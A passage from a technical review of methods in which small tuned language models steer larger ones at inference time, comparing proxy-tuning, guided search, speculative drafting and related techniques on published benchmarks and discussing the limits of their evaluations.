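In *Nudging*, Fei, Razeghi and Singh (2024) used proxy-tuning as a baseline on 11 sets of questions about mathematics, common sense, general knowledge and simple symbolic puzzles. By their averages, proxy-tuning closed roughly 85% of the gap for Llama-2-70B, 79% for Gemma-2-27B and 72% for OLMo-7B. These figures are approximate because they ran proxy-tuning on 200 questions per set and the other models on up to 1,000, and considered only tokens that were among the top 100 for all three models. For Gemma-2, most of the progress again comes from the small tuned model, which has 2 billion parameters and averages 55.7% alone, compared with 61.2% for the steered model and 74.4% for direct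 tuning. On a puzzle about joining the last letters of several words, steering got 25% right and direct tuning 82%.

Fei and colleagues' own method, in which the small tuned model writes a word wherever the large one is unsure, did better than proxy-tuning in all three model families where they tried both. With Llama-3, however, the tuned 8-billion-parameter model solved 73.3% of grade-school mathematics problems alone and only 68.5% when it guided the untuned 70-billion-parameter model. They attribute this to Meta's heavier tuning, which improved mathematics, coding and reasoning as well as style, so that the small tuned model had become better at mathematics than the large untuned one. They didn't run proxy-tuning on Llama-3, but the case for any of these methods assumes that the large untuned model has abilities the small tuned one lacks, and heavier tuning makes that less certain.

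Xie, Wan and colleagues (2025) make the most telling comparison in *Advanced Black-Box Tuning of Large Language Models with Limited API Calls*. They tuned models for 11 tasks with fixed answer options, such as deciding whether a review is positive or answering multiple-choice science questions. "Before task tuning" in this table means the model as its developers released it.

| Large model (small model) | Large, before task tuning | Large, steered | Large, directly tuned | Gap closed | Small, directly tuned |
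|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13B (7B) | 55.9 | 84.9 | 88.6 | 89% | 85.3 |
| Mistral-7B v0.2 (7B v0.1) | 77.2 | 81.9 | 90.4 | 35% | 87.5 |
| Qwen3-14B (8B) | 84.9 | 84.0 | 92.6 | −11% | 90.8 |
| R1-Distill-32B (14B) | 79.3 | 87.5 | 94.1 | 55% | 90.8 |

The Llama-2 row matches the old result almost exactly, but the other rows do not, and steering slightly lowered Qwen3-14B's score. The Mistral row pairs two models of the same size, so it provides little evidence about small models guiding large ones. In all four rows, the fully tuned small model alone scores higher than the steered large model. With lighter adapter tuning, the small model still scores higher in two of the four.

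A likely reason steering hurts is that a small model's tuning consists largely of corrections to its own mistakes. Suppose the small untuned model leans too far towards "positive" when it classifies reviews. Tuning pushes it back towards "negative", and adding the difference pushes the large model towards "negative" as well, though the large model may never have had the bias. A push in the right general direction still helps when the large model starts at 56%, but it can easily do more harm than good at 85%.

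*CPT* (2024), short for consistent proxy tuning, addresses this mismatch. Ordinary proxy-tuning trains the small model on its own errors, although three models together produce the final answer. Consistent proxy tuning computes the whole sum during training and adjusts the small model until the sum gives the right answer, so the small model learns a correction specific to this large model. In Xie and colleagues' tests, it raised the four steered averages to 86.4, 86.8, 91.8 and 92.8, closing about 90% of the gap for Qwen3 and R1-Distill. This is good evidence that the sum can work on newer models and that the independently tuned small pair was the problem.

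However, the repair requires the large model's scores for every training example, and the resulting small model fits only one large model, so the same pair of small models can no longer be reused with others. To reduce the number of scores needed, Xie and colleagues query the large model on a varied sample of one or two per cent of the training examples and fit a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts the remaining scores and estimates how uncertain each prediction is. The averages are about as good as with the full set of scores (86.9, 87.2, 92.1 and 92.5). The gain over the fully tuned small model alone is still less than two points in three of the four rows, and there is no gain in the Mistral row. These experiments also predicted only a handful of scores for a fixed set of options, which is far easier than predicting them for every word of a long answer.

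### Speed, access and mismatched vocabularies

Proxy-tuning slows generation by a factor of about 1.5 for a 70-billion-parameter model and 2.4 for a 13-billion-parameter one if the three models run one after another. Running them in parallel on separate hardware removes most of the delay. Mitchell and colleagues instead had the small tuned model draft several tokens at a time and the other two models check them all at once. On the ELI5 questions, this raised the speed from 6.1 to 15.1 tokens per second without changing the output.

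Access to the large model's scores is the harder constraint. Liu and colleagues had only GPT-3.5's top five log-probabilities when they tested whether a small pair could update its knowledge on multiple-choice questions about the news. GPT-3.5's training data ended in September 2021, and the questions dated from June 2022 to December 2023. The small pair was Llama-2-7B before and after further training on news articles. This training raised the small model's accuracy from 28.4% to 37.2%. Adding the difference between the pair's scores to GPT-3.5's raised the large model's accuracy from 54.2% to 56.5%, about 80 more correct answers out of some 3,500. The gain is striking in that both small models were far less accurate than GPT-3.5. But the team had searched for ten articles on each test question, so the small model was trained on material chosen for this test, and there was no directly tuned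 GPT-3.5 for comparison.

Combining the models' scores also requires a shared vocabulary, but one model may treat "worker" as a single token while another splits it into "work" and "er". *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time* solves this by converting each model's token predictions into predictions of the next byte. Bytes are the units in which computers store text, and an ordinary English letter takes up one. The method lists the ways the model's own tokens could cover the text so far, including tokens that run past its end. It groups these by the next byte each would produce and adds up their probabilities. After "work", for example, the tokens "worker" and "worked" both contribute to the probability of "e". All models converted this way share the same small vocabulary, so their scores can be added and subtracted as usual.

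The team used this to steer Llama-3.1-8B with an OLMo-2 pair of 1 billion parameters:

| Test | Llama-3.1-8B, untuned | OLMo-2-1B, tuned | Llama-3.1-8B, steered |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2 (open-ended instructions) | 0.9 | 33.5 | 33.5 |
| GSM8K (arithmetic word problems) | 55.3 | 51.9 | 76.6 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 27.8 | 35.2 | 59.5 |

The GSM8K and MMLU results are the best recent evidence for the original idea, because the steered model beats both parent models by more than 20 points and the small pair comes from a different developer than the large model. On open-ended instructions, the steered model does no better than the 1-billion model alone. The comparison includes no directly tuned Llama, so it can't show how much of the gap to direct tuning the method closes. Generating everything byte by byte is also slow, because an English token is about four and a half characters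 long and so takes several steps instead of one.

*CoSteer* (2026) also adds a small model's score difference to the large model's scores, but the difference comes from private context instead of tuning. The method is meant to let a large cloud model personalize its writing without receiving the user's personal files. A small model on the user's device reads the request twice, once with the private material (such as past reviews or a profile) and once without it. The difference between its two sets of scores captures what the private material changes. At each step, the cloud model sends its scores to the device, which adds the difference, picks a token, and sends back only that token. By default, CoSteer refines the scores over several rounds instead of adding the difference once, with a KL penalty that keeps them near the cloud model's own.

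Here, the counterpart of direct tuning is giving the large model the private material. When a Qwen2.5 model of 1.5 billion parameters guided one of 7 billion, GPT-4o rated the personal quality of the writing at 7.63 out of 10 for the large model without the material, 8.50 with CoSteer and 8.60 with the material. CoSteer therefore closed about 90% of the gap. Other pairings did less well. When a 7-billion model guided one of 32 billion, CoSteer scored 8.64, but the 7-billion model with the private material had already scored 8.60 alone. When a 0.6-billion model guided a 32-billion one, the scores for following stated preferences, such as a wish for creative or concise answers, barely changed.

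CoSteer also beat proxy-tuning on most measures in a test of personalised abstracts, reviews and posts, and it needs no training. However, it needs a network round trip for each token and the cloud model's scores over the vocabulary at every step, which OpenAI's interface did not provide in the GPT-3.5 experiment. It also protects privacy only partly, because the private files stay on the device but the cloud receives every word of the finished text. Text personal enough to be useful may well reveal some of what the files contain.

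## Choosing among the large model's continuations, tested with known rewards and judges

Weak-to-strong search uses the same log-probability difference as proxy-tuning, but only to choose among continuations that the large model has written. Zhou and colleagues call the procedure chunk-level beam search.

### How chunk-level beam search works

The user chooses three numbers: W, the number of partial answers to keep; K, the number of continuations to sample from each; and L, the length of each continuation in tokens. One round goes as follows:

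1. The large model samples K continuations of L tokens from each of the W partial answers.
2. The small tuned and untuned models each compute the log-probability of every extended answer, starting from its first token.
3. The software subtracts the untuned model's figure from the tuned model's to get a score.
4. It keeps the W extended answers with the highest scores and discards the rest.

The rounds continue until every answer in the set is complete, and the user gets the one with the highest score. An answer that finishes early keeps its score and is still compared with the others as they grow.

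Here is one round with W = 4, K = 4 and L = 5, using invented scores. The four partial answers produce 16 candidates, and the survivors are in bold.

| Partial answer | Score so far | Scores after each of its four continuations |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1.2 | **1.7**, 1.0, **1.3**, 0.3 |
| B | 0.9 | **1.8**, 1.1, 0.5, 0.9 |
| C | 0.4 | 0.7, 0.3, **1.6**, −0.2 |
| D | −0.3 | 0.5, −0.2, −0.8, 0.1 |

Two of the next four partial answers come from A and none from D. One of D's continuations added 0.8, more than any of A's did, but the score covers the whole answer so far, and D's score was too low for that gain to make up the difference.

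Two familiar methods are special cases. If W is 1 and L is unlimited, the large model writes K complete answers and the software keeps the best one, which is best-of-N sampling. If L is 1 and K covers every token in the vocabulary, the procedure becomes ordinary beam search on the small pair's score.

Choosing among short continuations makes better use of the same amount of sampling than choosing among whole answers, as best-of-N does. Suppose that an answer consists of ten five-token continuations, and that one in 16 of the continuations the model generates is especially good. A search with W = 1 and K = 16 finds a good continuation in about 64% of rounds, so its answer contains about six. Best-of-16 generates the same amount of text, but the best of its 16 answers will usually contain only two or three.

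Sampling also keeps the search close to the large model, because in chunk-level beam search the small pair can choose only among continuations that the large model has proposed. Ordinary beam search on the small pair's score would consider tokens to which the large model assigns almost no probability, so it would need an explicit KL penalty, which requires the large model's probabilities. Chunk-level beam search uses only the large model's text, which the small models split into their own tokens, so it needs neither logits nor a shared vocabulary. Sampling more continuations or shortening them gives the small pair more influence, but a search that is too thorough can over-optimize the score. *Alignment-Aware Decoding* (2025) reports a similar problem with beam search on token-level implicit rewards, where adding beams can make the output worse.

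### Tests with a known reward

Zhou and colleagues used two gold rewards to test whether a small pair's preferences carry over to a larger model, so they knew exactly what the pair was supposed to learn. The first rewards positive continuations of film reviews. It is the log of the odds that a text is positive, according to a sentiment classifier, so a score of 4.6 means odds of about 100 to 1. The second scores summaries of Reddit posts and comes from a Llama-2-7B model that the team trained on human comparisons of summaries.

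The team used each gold reward to label which text in a pair was better, with some randomness so that the labels resembled human choices. They then trained GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, on these labels. The "untuned" model in the small pair had already been through supervised fine-tuning on the task, and the tuned model had DPO as well. The pair steered four models that had only been pretrained: GPT-2 Large, GPT-2 XL, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, which is about 65 times the size of the small GPT-2. The team then used the gold reward to score the results on 1,000 test prompts.

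On summaries, the search clearly beat best-of-16 and emulated fine-tuning, and nearly matched direct tuning. Most of the large models already wrote better summaries than the small tuned model that guided them, but the search still improved them.

On film reviews, emulated fine-tuning did best on the two GPT-2 models, the only ones that share the small pair's vocabulary. It needed the right steering strength, and λ = 4 worked best of the five values the team tried. The search used W, K, L = 4, 4, 5 throughout, so it might have done better with tuning too.

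Zhou and colleagues suggest that making a review positive mostly means changing single words, such as "hate" to "love", which token-level steering does well. A good summary depends on choices that span several words, such as which event to mention. Their other experiments fit this explanation. With 16 samples per round, the best setting for reviews was to keep one partial answer and sample 16 continuations from it, while for summaries it was to keep eight and sample two from each. Keeping several probably helps when an opening that looks worse can lead to a better summary. The explanation is plausible, but two tasks are too few to test it well.

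A follow-up by an overlapping team tested whether the small pair's difference is the best score for this kind of search. In *Inference-Time Language Model Alignment via Integrated Value Guidance*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024) trained a separate model to predict an answer's final reward from its opening. On both the review and summary tasks, this model chose better among continuations than the small pair did, but the small pair was better at adjusting individual tokens. Both scorers started from GPT-2 and learned from the same preference data, so the comparison is fair.

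Combining the two worked best. On a test of open-ended instructions, Llama-2-7B-chat's win rate was 10.0% unguided, 12.0% when the small pair chose the continuations and 13.8% when the trained scorer did. It reached 16.5% when the small pair also adjusted each token. The scorer in that test had learned from one of the strongest reward models then available, so its advantage may come partly from better training data. The result fits the theoretical concern that a small pair's running total only approximates the value of a large model's unfinished answer.

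### Tests with GPT-4 as the judge

The other main test was AlpacaEval 2.0, a set of 805 instructions. For each instruction, GPT-4 Turbo compares the model's answer with one it wrote, and the win rate is corrected for length. Zhou and colleagues steered models already tuned to follow instructions, using two published pairs of small models, Zephyr and Tulu, with 7 billion parameters per model. On their own, the tuned Zephyr model has a win rate of 13.2% and the tuned Tulu model 9.5%.

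| Large model | Unguided | Best-of-N, Zephyr | Search, Zephyr | Best-of-N, Tulu | Search, Tulu |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-chat | 10.1 | 13.1 | 13.7 | 11.6 | 13.2 |
| Llama-2-70B-chat | 16.2 | 17.6 | 19.1 | 16.7 | 19.0 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 22.9 | 25.4 | 27.2 | 22.4 | 26.0 |
| Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 34.4 | 36.6 | 37.9 | 36.0 | 39.1 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct | 16.0 | 19.6 | 20.1 | 18.6 | 19.8 |

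(Best-of-N used 16 samples for the 7B and 8B models and four for the others, which matches the number the search used.)

The search improved all five models with both guides, by about 3.6 points on average. A guide that wins about 10% of comparisons can improve a model that wins 34% because it only has to rank the large model's answers, not write good ones itself. The tuned Tulu model scores only 0.4 points higher than its untuned version (9.5% against 9.0%), yet guiding the search with the difference between them raised Llama-3-70B-Instruct's score by 4.7 points.

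Some of the gain comes from sampling several answers and keeping one. With Zephyr as the guide, best-of-N achieved about two thirds of the search's average gain, and with Tulu about a third. On GPT-3.5, the search with Zephyr beat best-of-N by half a point, which is well within the sampling error for 805 prompts (about 1.4 points). The team used 100-token continuations there because OpenAI's interface had to reprocess the whole text for every request, and this left the small pair few chances to choose.

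The improvement seems to come from the small pair. When the team ran beam search on the large models' own probabilities, without a guide, Llama-3-70B-Instruct gained half a point and Llama-3-8B-Instruct lost one. Emulated fine-tuning, which they could run only on the Llama-2 models, changed the win rate by about a point at most. The search also scored higher than the other methods in 18 of 20 comparisons using two separate reward models. The team didn't include a directly tuned large model because they couldn't reproduce the training that produced Zephyr and Tulu, so nobody can compute how much of the gap to direct tuning the search closes.

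### Going back to discarded openings

Chunk-level beam search can't return to a partial answer once it has dropped it. Ding, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *W2S-AlignTree*, replaced it with Monte Carlo tree search, a method best known from programs that play Go. The software stores every partial answer it has tried as a branch of a tree. In each round it starts at the root and follows the branch with the highest priority until it reaches an end, where the large model adds several new continuations. The priority of a branch is

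score + c × P × √(visits to parent) / (1 + visits to branch) × (1 + w × H)

The score is the small pair's log-probability difference, P is the probability the large model gives to the continuation (averaged over its tokens), and H is the entropy of the large model's predictions, which is high when the probability is spread over many possible next tokens. The constants c and w set how much the search explores. The second term shrinks each time the search visits a branch, so the search eventually tries branches it has visited less often, especially where H is high.

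After scoring the new continuations, the software passes the highest score back up the tree. Programs for games usually pass back an average because an opponent will choose some of the moves, but text generation has no opponent and needs only one good answer. Passing back the average instead lowered Llama-3-8B's score on summaries from 2.18 to 1.46. Once the search ends, the small pair scores the complete answers from the most promising branches, and the software returns the one with the highest score.

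Ding and colleagues trained their own GPT-2 pair for film reviews and summaries, following the design of the earlier study. These are some of the gold rewards for summaries:

| Large model | Unguided | Best-of-16 | Chunk-level beam search | W2S-AlignTree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | −0.08 | 0.08 | 0.48 | 0.84 |
| Llama-3-8B | 1.57 | 1.43 | 1.89 | 2.19 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.73 | 1.60 | 1.66 | 2.03 |
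| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.56 | 1.95 | 2.08 | 2.02 |
| Llama-2-7B-chat | 2.14 | 1.81 | 1.33 | 2.78 |

Guidance raises Llama-3-8B's score from 1.57 to 2.19, a gain of 0.62. The paper's headline result is a gain of 0.30, about half as much, because it starts from 1.89, the score with chunk-level beam search. The small tuned model scores only 0.12 by itself.

In the same table, chunk-level beam search lowered the score of Qwen2.5-7B slightly and that of Llama-2-7B-chat a lot, from 2.14 to 1.33. The tree search improved both models with the same small pair as its guide, so the guide can't be the only cause of the drop. The tree search may have done better because it takes the large model's own probabilities into account when choosing where to search, or because the team picked its settings for each model, while chunk-level beam search used W, K, L = 4, 4, 5 for all of them.

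On film reviews, the tree search scored almost as high as direct tuning. Llama-3-8B scored 2.25 unguided, 4.53 with chunk-level beam search, 4.78 with the tree search and 4.82 after DPO, so the two searches closed 89% and 98% of the gap between the unguided and DPO-tuned models. But the scores are the log-odds that a review is positive, and 4.53 and 4.78 correspond to probabilities of 98.9% and 99.2%, a difference few readers would notice. The small tuned model's own score of 4.09 already corresponds to 98.4%.

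The advantage is also less consistent on general instructions. With Llama-3.2-1B as the small pair, the tree search came first on six of eight large models, but chunk-level beam search beat it on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, two of the three that scored highest without guidance.

Other papers change the scorer or the kind of model instead of the search. *From Outcomes to Processes* (2025) runs chunk-level beam search with a reward model in place of the small pair. *Test-Time Weak-to-Strong Alignment* (2026) uses a small pair's implicit reward to guide a large flow-matching model, which generates data by gradually transforming random noise.

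### Letting the small model write the drafts

Search is slow because the large model generates a lot of text that the search then discards. Reward-shifted speculative sampling reduces this work by having the small tuned model write drafts and the large model check them. It builds on ordinary speculative sampling, which uses drafts only for speed. In the ordinary method, a rule for accepting or replacing drafted tokens makes the output follow the large model's own distribution exactly.

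A tuned drafter gains nothing under the ordinary rule, which cancels its influence on the output. It also wastes more drafts. When Li and colleagues tuned a drafter of 125 million parameters for OPT-6.7B, one of Meta's older models, the share of accepted tokens fell from 33% to 8%. Their new rule accepts a drafted token with probability

min(1, large model's probability / small untuned model's probability)

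The tuned model's probability no longer appears, so the rule doesn't penalise a token because tuning made it more likely. If the software rejects a token, it draws a replacement from those that the large model rates higher than the small untuned model does, in proportion to

small tuned model's probability × (large model's probability / small untuned model's probability − 1)

Suppose that a reply can begin with "Sorry" or "Sure", and that the three models give these words the following invented probabilities:

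| | "Sorry" | "Sure" |
|---|---|---|
| Small model, tuned | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Small model, untuned | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Large model | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Output | 0.3 | 0.7 |

The software accepts "Sorry" half the time (0.2 / 0.4) and "Sure" every time. It replaces each rejected "Sorry" with "Sure". The output is "Sorry" 30% of the time, up from the large model's 20%. Proxy-tuning with λ = 1 would give 36%. The two methods differ because the products of probabilities and ratios add to 0.83 here, and the proof behind the new rule assumes they add to 1. Like proxy-tuning, the method needs a shared vocabulary and the large model's probabilities.

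Li and colleagues tested it on prompts from a dataset of human preferences about helpful and harmless replies. The gold reward came from a model trained on the same dataset.

| Large model | Unguided | Ordinary speculative sampling | Best-of-N | Reward-shifted | Seconds per reply: unguided / best-of-N / reward-shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 5.63 | 5.74 | 6.37 | 6.14 | 6.5 / 58.0 / 10.7 |
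| OPT-6.7B | 3.21 | 2.00 | 3.28 | 3.88 | 5.5 / 22.7 / 7.8 |
| OPT-13B | 3.13 | 3.85 | 3.49 | 4.06 | 9.5 / 69.4 / 13.6 |

(Best-of-N used a separate small reward model to choose among ten replies for Llama-3-8B and five for the OPT models.)

The method was three to five times faster than best-of-N, though still slower than the unguided model. It had the highest reward on both OPT models, but on Llama-3-8B, best-of-N and two faster searches that also use a reward model had higher rewards, from 6.37 to 6.44.

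However, the rewards look unreliable. Ordinary speculative sampling should score the same as the unguided model, since it produces the same distribution. In the table it scores 1.21 lower on OPT-6.7B and 0.72 higher on OPT-13B, while the new method's gains are only 0.67 and 0.93. The cause could be chance, since the figures come from a single run, or a fault in the implementation. Either way, differences of this size don't establish much.

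It is also unclear whether the small models had learned anything that could improve the large ones. DPO lowered both OPT drafters' scores on the same gold reward, one from 3.55 to 3.18 and the other from 3.59 to 3.45. If the gains on the large models are real, they probably don't come from the small models having learned this reward.

### What each kind of test can show

A gold reward in the strict sense both produces the small pair's training data and grades the results. Because the goal is the same in both, if the steered model falls short, either the small model must have learned the reward badly or what it learned must not have transferred. The experimenter can also tune the large model directly on the same reward, and can check whether the gold reward starts to fall as the small pair's score keeps rising. None of this is possible with ready-made guides such as Zephyr and a judge such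 as GPT-4, because nobody knows exactly what Zephyr was tuned to do or how GPT-4 weighs one answer against another.

A gold reward counts as the true measure of quality only because researchers define it that way. Zhou and colleagues' summary scorer agreed with human choices 73.6% of the time, and Ding and colleagues' version 72%, so a model could score higher without writing better summaries. The sentiment reward measures only positivity. In one set of sample reviews, the highest score went to a directly tuned GPT-2 Large whose single sentence concluded, "I still find this film a very enjoyable movie."

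Researchers also use "gold" more loosely. In Ding and colleagues' tests on general instructions, the gold rewards were two existing reward models that had played no part in tuning the small pair. These models serve as judges, so a low score could mean either that the tuning failed to transfer or that the judges favor different responses from those the tuning rewarded.

A judge can show that guidance helps across many kinds of request, by a standard the small pair wasn't trained on. This is closer to what users care about, but the judge has biases. GPT-4 tends to favour longer answers, so *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024) introduced the correction for length. As *RainbowPO* (2024) describes it, a regression predicts the judge's preference from the instruction, the model and the difference in length between the two answers, and the corrected win rate removes the effect of length. The correction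 raised the correlation between AlpacaEval's ranking of models and one based on human votes from 0.93 to 0.98.

The correction reduced the gain in win rate from 6.3 points to 3.5 for Llama-3-70B-Instruct with Zephyr as the guide, but raised it from 2.0 points to 4.1 for GPT-3.5. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) warns that the corrected estimate can be poor when a model's answers are all long or all short, because the regression then has little variation in length to use.

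A model judge can also be fooled. *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (2024) constructed one fixed answer, unrelated to the instructions, that achieved a corrected win rate of 86.5% on AlpacaEval 2.0. Weak-to-strong search is unlikely to select anything so extreme, because it chooses among a large model's ordinary answers, but it could still favour features that the judge scores highly and readers don't value.

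Win rates also depend on the opponent. *LLMdoctor* (2026), another method in which a 7-billion-parameter model guides larger ones, reports a win rate of 82.5% on AlpacaEval 2.0 for a 70-billion-parameter model, and 82.0% for the same model tuned with DPO. These rates aren't comparable with the 39% for Llama-3-70B-Instruct, because the opponent was a 7-billion-parameter model rather than GPT-4 Turbo. The half-point lead over DPO is smaller than the sampling error.

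Finally, a commercial judge may become unavailable. OpenAI's *Deprecations* page lists shutdown dates of 28 September 2026 for GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct and 23 October 2026 for GPT-4 Turbo. Researchers can rerun the gold-reward experiments because the models are public, but they can no longer repeat the GPT-3.5 test through OpenAI's standard interface.

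## Measurements of which words need the small model's help

A pair of small models adjusts the large model's scores at every token, but many of those adjustments may make no difference. Several teams have examined individual answers to find the tokens where tuning, or guidance that imitates it, changes what the large model writes. If these tokens are few and easy to find, a small model could adjust the scores only at those tokens.

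### How often an untuned model agrees with its tuned version

*RAST* (Ouyang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) studied reinforcement learning (RL) on mathematics problems, where a program rewards the model when its final answer is correct. It used SimpleRL, a set of public models that other researchers had trained this way from Alibaba's untuned Qwen2.5 models, to find out how much of an RL-trained model's text the untuned model would have written anyway.

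They took 50 of the RL-trained model's solutions to problems from MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. At each position, they gave the untuned model the solution so far and compared its most probable next token with the token that actually came next. For a solution of n tokens,

match rate = number of matching tokens / (n − 1)

The average was 96.0% for models with 7 billion parameters, 95.6% for 14 billion and 95.2% for 32 billion. The mismatches tended to fall on words that begin a check, a new approach or a step back, such as "instead". The team concluded that reinforcement learning adjusts a few key tokens, and hypothesised that these adjustments hardly depend on model size, so a pair of small models could supply them to a large one. Their method, RAST, computes the same sum as proxy-tuning with λ = 1, and its pair is one small model before and after reinforcement learning.

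| Test | Untuned 32B | RL-trained 14B alone | 32B steered by the 14B pair | RL-trained 32B | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 68.6 | 78.2 | 80.7 | 81.3 | 95% |
| AIME 2024 | 3.3 | 14.4 | 18.3 | 27.6 | 62% |
| AMC 2023 | 52.5 | 58.7 | 65.2 | 69.6 | 74% |
| Minerva | 21.0 | 32.2 | 34.2 | 33.6 | 105% |
| OlympiadBench | 33.1 | 42.9 | 43.5 | 44.9 | 88% |
| GSM8K | 93.1 | 94.6 | 95.3 | 95.7 | 85% |

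Steering with the 14-billion-parameter pair closed 85% of the gap on average, and steering with a 7-billion pair closed 63%. The steered model also beat the RL-trained 14-billion model on all six tests, by an average of 2.7 points. The RL-trained 32-billion model's lead over that 14-billion model was about twice as large.

The baseline scores for the untuned model, however, come from a single run in which it always chose the most probable token, while the other scores are averages over 32 random samples. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so the baseline of 3.3% is one correct answer. *Sparse but Critical* (2026), a study of the same untuned model by Alibaba's Qwen Pilot Team, reports an average of 8.2% over 32 samples. From that baseline, steering would close about 52% of the AIME gap instead of 62%.

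The method also helped on programming tests and with Llama models. A pair of 7-billion-parameter models raised a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model's average score on three programming tests from 62.1 to 66.5. A pair of 8-billion-parameter models raised Llama-3.1-70B's score from 56.1 to 82.2 on GSM8K, but only from 0 to 2.8 on AIME. Ouyang and colleagues suggest that the GSM8K gain was large partly because the small model had trained on similar problems.

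Steering raised the 32-billion-parameter model's rate on the match test from 95.2% to 96.4%. This removed only about a quarter of the mismatches, although steering closed most of the accuracy gap on the same problems. Many of the remaining mismatches are probably harmless, such as two ways of wording the same step.

The steered model also used words associated with branching out, checking and backtracking about as often as the RL-trained model did. In one worked example, the KL divergence between the untuned and steered models was 837.9 at the word "check" and usually below 1 elsewhere. The 837.9 figure is hard to believe, because it would require the steered model to give some token a probability below one in 10³⁶⁰. At most, it indicates where a large shift occurred.

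### What a high match rate leaves out

Suppose an untuned model would write a 100-word answer saying that a mushroom is safe to eat, and tuning only inserts the word "not". The match rate along the tuned model's answer would be about 99%, even though the two answers would give opposite advice.

The test also returns the untuned model to the RL-trained model's text after every mismatch, which doesn't happen in ordinary use. The RL-trained model's MATH500 solutions average about 660 tokens, so a match rate of 95.2% means roughly 31 mismatches per solution. An untuned model writing on its own would diverge from that text at the first mismatch, and the match rate doesn't measure what it would write after that.

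Some of the agreement between models also arises because many tokens in mathematical text are almost fully determined by the tokens before them. *Sparse but Critical* found that the tokens on which the untuned and RL-trained models agree most closely are mainly numerals, operators and other parts of equations.

The same study tested directly whether the few differences matter. At each step, the software computed the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two models' next-token probabilities. This is a symmetric relative of KL divergence, which is zero when two distributions match and never exceeds log 2, about 0.69. The untuned model wrote the answer, except that the RL-trained model chose the token wherever the divergence exceeded a threshold. The team also ran the experiment in reverse, inserting the untuned model's choices into the RL-trained model's answers. These are the results on AIME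 2024 for SimpleRL and for DAPO, a training method that lets the model move further from its starting point:

| Main writer | Source of inserted tokens | Tokens changed per answer | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned 32B | SimpleRL | 38 (3.9%) | 8.2% | over 25% |
| SimpleRL | Untuned 32B | 29 (5.0%) | 25.5% | under 8.3% |
| Untuned 32B | DAPO | 280 (7.8%) | 8.2% | over 44% |
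| DAPO | Untuned 32B | 173 (10.1%) | 44.8% | under 8.5% |

(The counts exclude cases where both models chose the same token.)

Two models can agree on about 95% of tokens while one solves three times as many problems as the other. Accuracy changed gradually with the number of swaps allowed, and even the first few made a measurable difference. Most of the untuned model's replacement tokens looked reasonable, so a reader couldn't easily have told which would spoil the solution.

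This is good evidence that a few tokens can account for most of the benefit of reinforcement learning. It is weaker evidence that a small model can supply those tokens, because the RL-trained model in this experiment was as large as the untuned one and had to run at every step to find where to intervene. RAST's benchmark results are better evidence that a small model can supply them.

The proportion of changed tokens also depends on the training method. The two models' predictions were nearly identical at more than 98% of positions for SimpleRL, but at only about 83% for DAPO. Supervised fine-tuning changed many more positions than DAPO did, and the changes occurred throughout the answer. RAST's 95% figure therefore doesn't apply to tuning in general.

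### Letting the small model write the opening

*Sparse but Critical* found the largest average differences at the start of answers, with a smaller rise at the end, though individual answers had sharp differences throughout. Song and colleagues based Weak-to-Strong Decoding on the idea that the start of an answer is the hard part.

They took more than 700 well-aligned answers and kept the first 100 tokens of each. Large untuned models then wrote nine openings of their own for each prompt. When the models continued from the well-aligned opening, a reward model gave the finished answers high scores, but the untuned models had assigned that opening only moderate probability compared with their own. The team also measured how predictable the next 50 tokens of a well-aligned answer were as the model was given more of the answer. Predictability improved fastest at the beginning, though part of that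 improvement would occur with any text, because more context usually makes the next words easier to predict.

The small model drafts up to 512 tokens, and the large model takes over once the geometric mean of the probabilities it assigns to six consecutive tokens reaches 0.8. Averaging prevents one easy word from triggering the switch. If the large model gives five of the tokens a probability of 0.95 and the sixth 0.3, the mean is 0.78, so the small model keeps writing.

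The drafter, Pilot-3B, is a 3-billion-parameter Llama model that the team tuned further with DPO on about 31,000 prompts. The prompts cover general helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, but not mathematics or programming. Several tuned models wrote candidate answers, and a reward model picked the better and worse ones. One of those tuned models had 70 billion parameters, so the drafter learned partly from a much larger model.

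| Large untuned model | AlpacaEval 2, unguided | Examples in the prompt | Weak-to-Strong Decoding | GSM8K, unguided | GSM8K, Weak-to-Strong Decoding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B | 2.5 | 7.8 | 20.1 | 82.2 | 82.2 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 2.5 | 9.8 | 23.7 | 82.3 | 82.5 |
| Gemma-2-27B | 3.3 | 9.0 | 23.3 | 82.6 | 85.5 |

(The AlpacaEval figures are win rates corrected for length.)

The method improved open-ended answers without making performance in mathematics worse, although tuning had made Pilot-3B worse at both mathematics and programming. Generation took about as long per token as with the large model alone. The main comparison doesn't include directly tuned large models or Pilot-3B writing whole answers, so it doesn't measure how much the large model contributes to the win rate.

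Other results suggest that the difficulty extends beyond the first few sentences. When a stricter switching rule made Pilot-3B write more of each answer, the AlpacaEval win rate of Llama-3-70B rose sharply. In a sample of 100 answers, 57% of the switches came when the draft was in the middle of a detailed answer and another 33% while it was still analysing the question, so the "opening" can be a substantial part of the response.

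On GSM8K, the large model usually took over early and the settings hardly mattered. But a good opening could not make up for a lack of ability in the model that continued from it. Pilot-3B solves 77% of the problems alone and Gemma-2-2B solves 34%. When Pilot-3B wrote the openings for Gemma-2-2B, the two together solved only 39%.

### Intervening where the large model is unsure

If the small model hands over to the large one at a fixed point, it can't help with later decisions in the answer. Nudging, by Fei and colleagues, lets the small tuned model return whenever the large untuned model seems uncertain. The large model writes until the probability of its most likely next token falls below a threshold, usually 0.3 or 0.4. The small model then writes one word, and the large model continues.

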